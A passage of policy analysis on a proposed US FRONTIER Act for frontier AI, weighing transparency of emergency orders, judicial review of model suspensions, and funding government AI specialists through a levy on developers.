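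Publishing the reasons for decisions lets rivals and journalists notice when officials treat similar companies differently. The FRONTIER Act would require the Secretary of Commerce to publish each final emergency order, with secrets removed, and to send every order to Congress within three days. But provisional orders could stay unpublished, so the public might not learn for weeks why a model had become unavailable. Developers would also decide what to remove from the public versions of their evaluators' reports, though a state attorney general who had joined the reporting system could ask federal officials to review the cuts.

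A court can check whether officials followed the law, but judges usually know less about AI than the officials do. Under the FRONTIER Act, a suspension comes first and any review by a judge comes later. This would be less risky for small developers if a judge had to review every suspension within a few days.

None of these safeguards works well if officials cannot understand the evidence. A hundred specialists at $400,000 each would cost $40 million a year, about 0.06 per cent of Anthropic's revenue at its recent rate. A levy on large developers could pay for them, so their funding would not depend on Congress's yearly budget. But if the levy were a fixed share of revenue, the agency's income would grow with the industry, and officials might hesitate to slow the industry down. Congress could avoid this by setting the agency's budget for several years at a time and dividing the bill among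 the developers.
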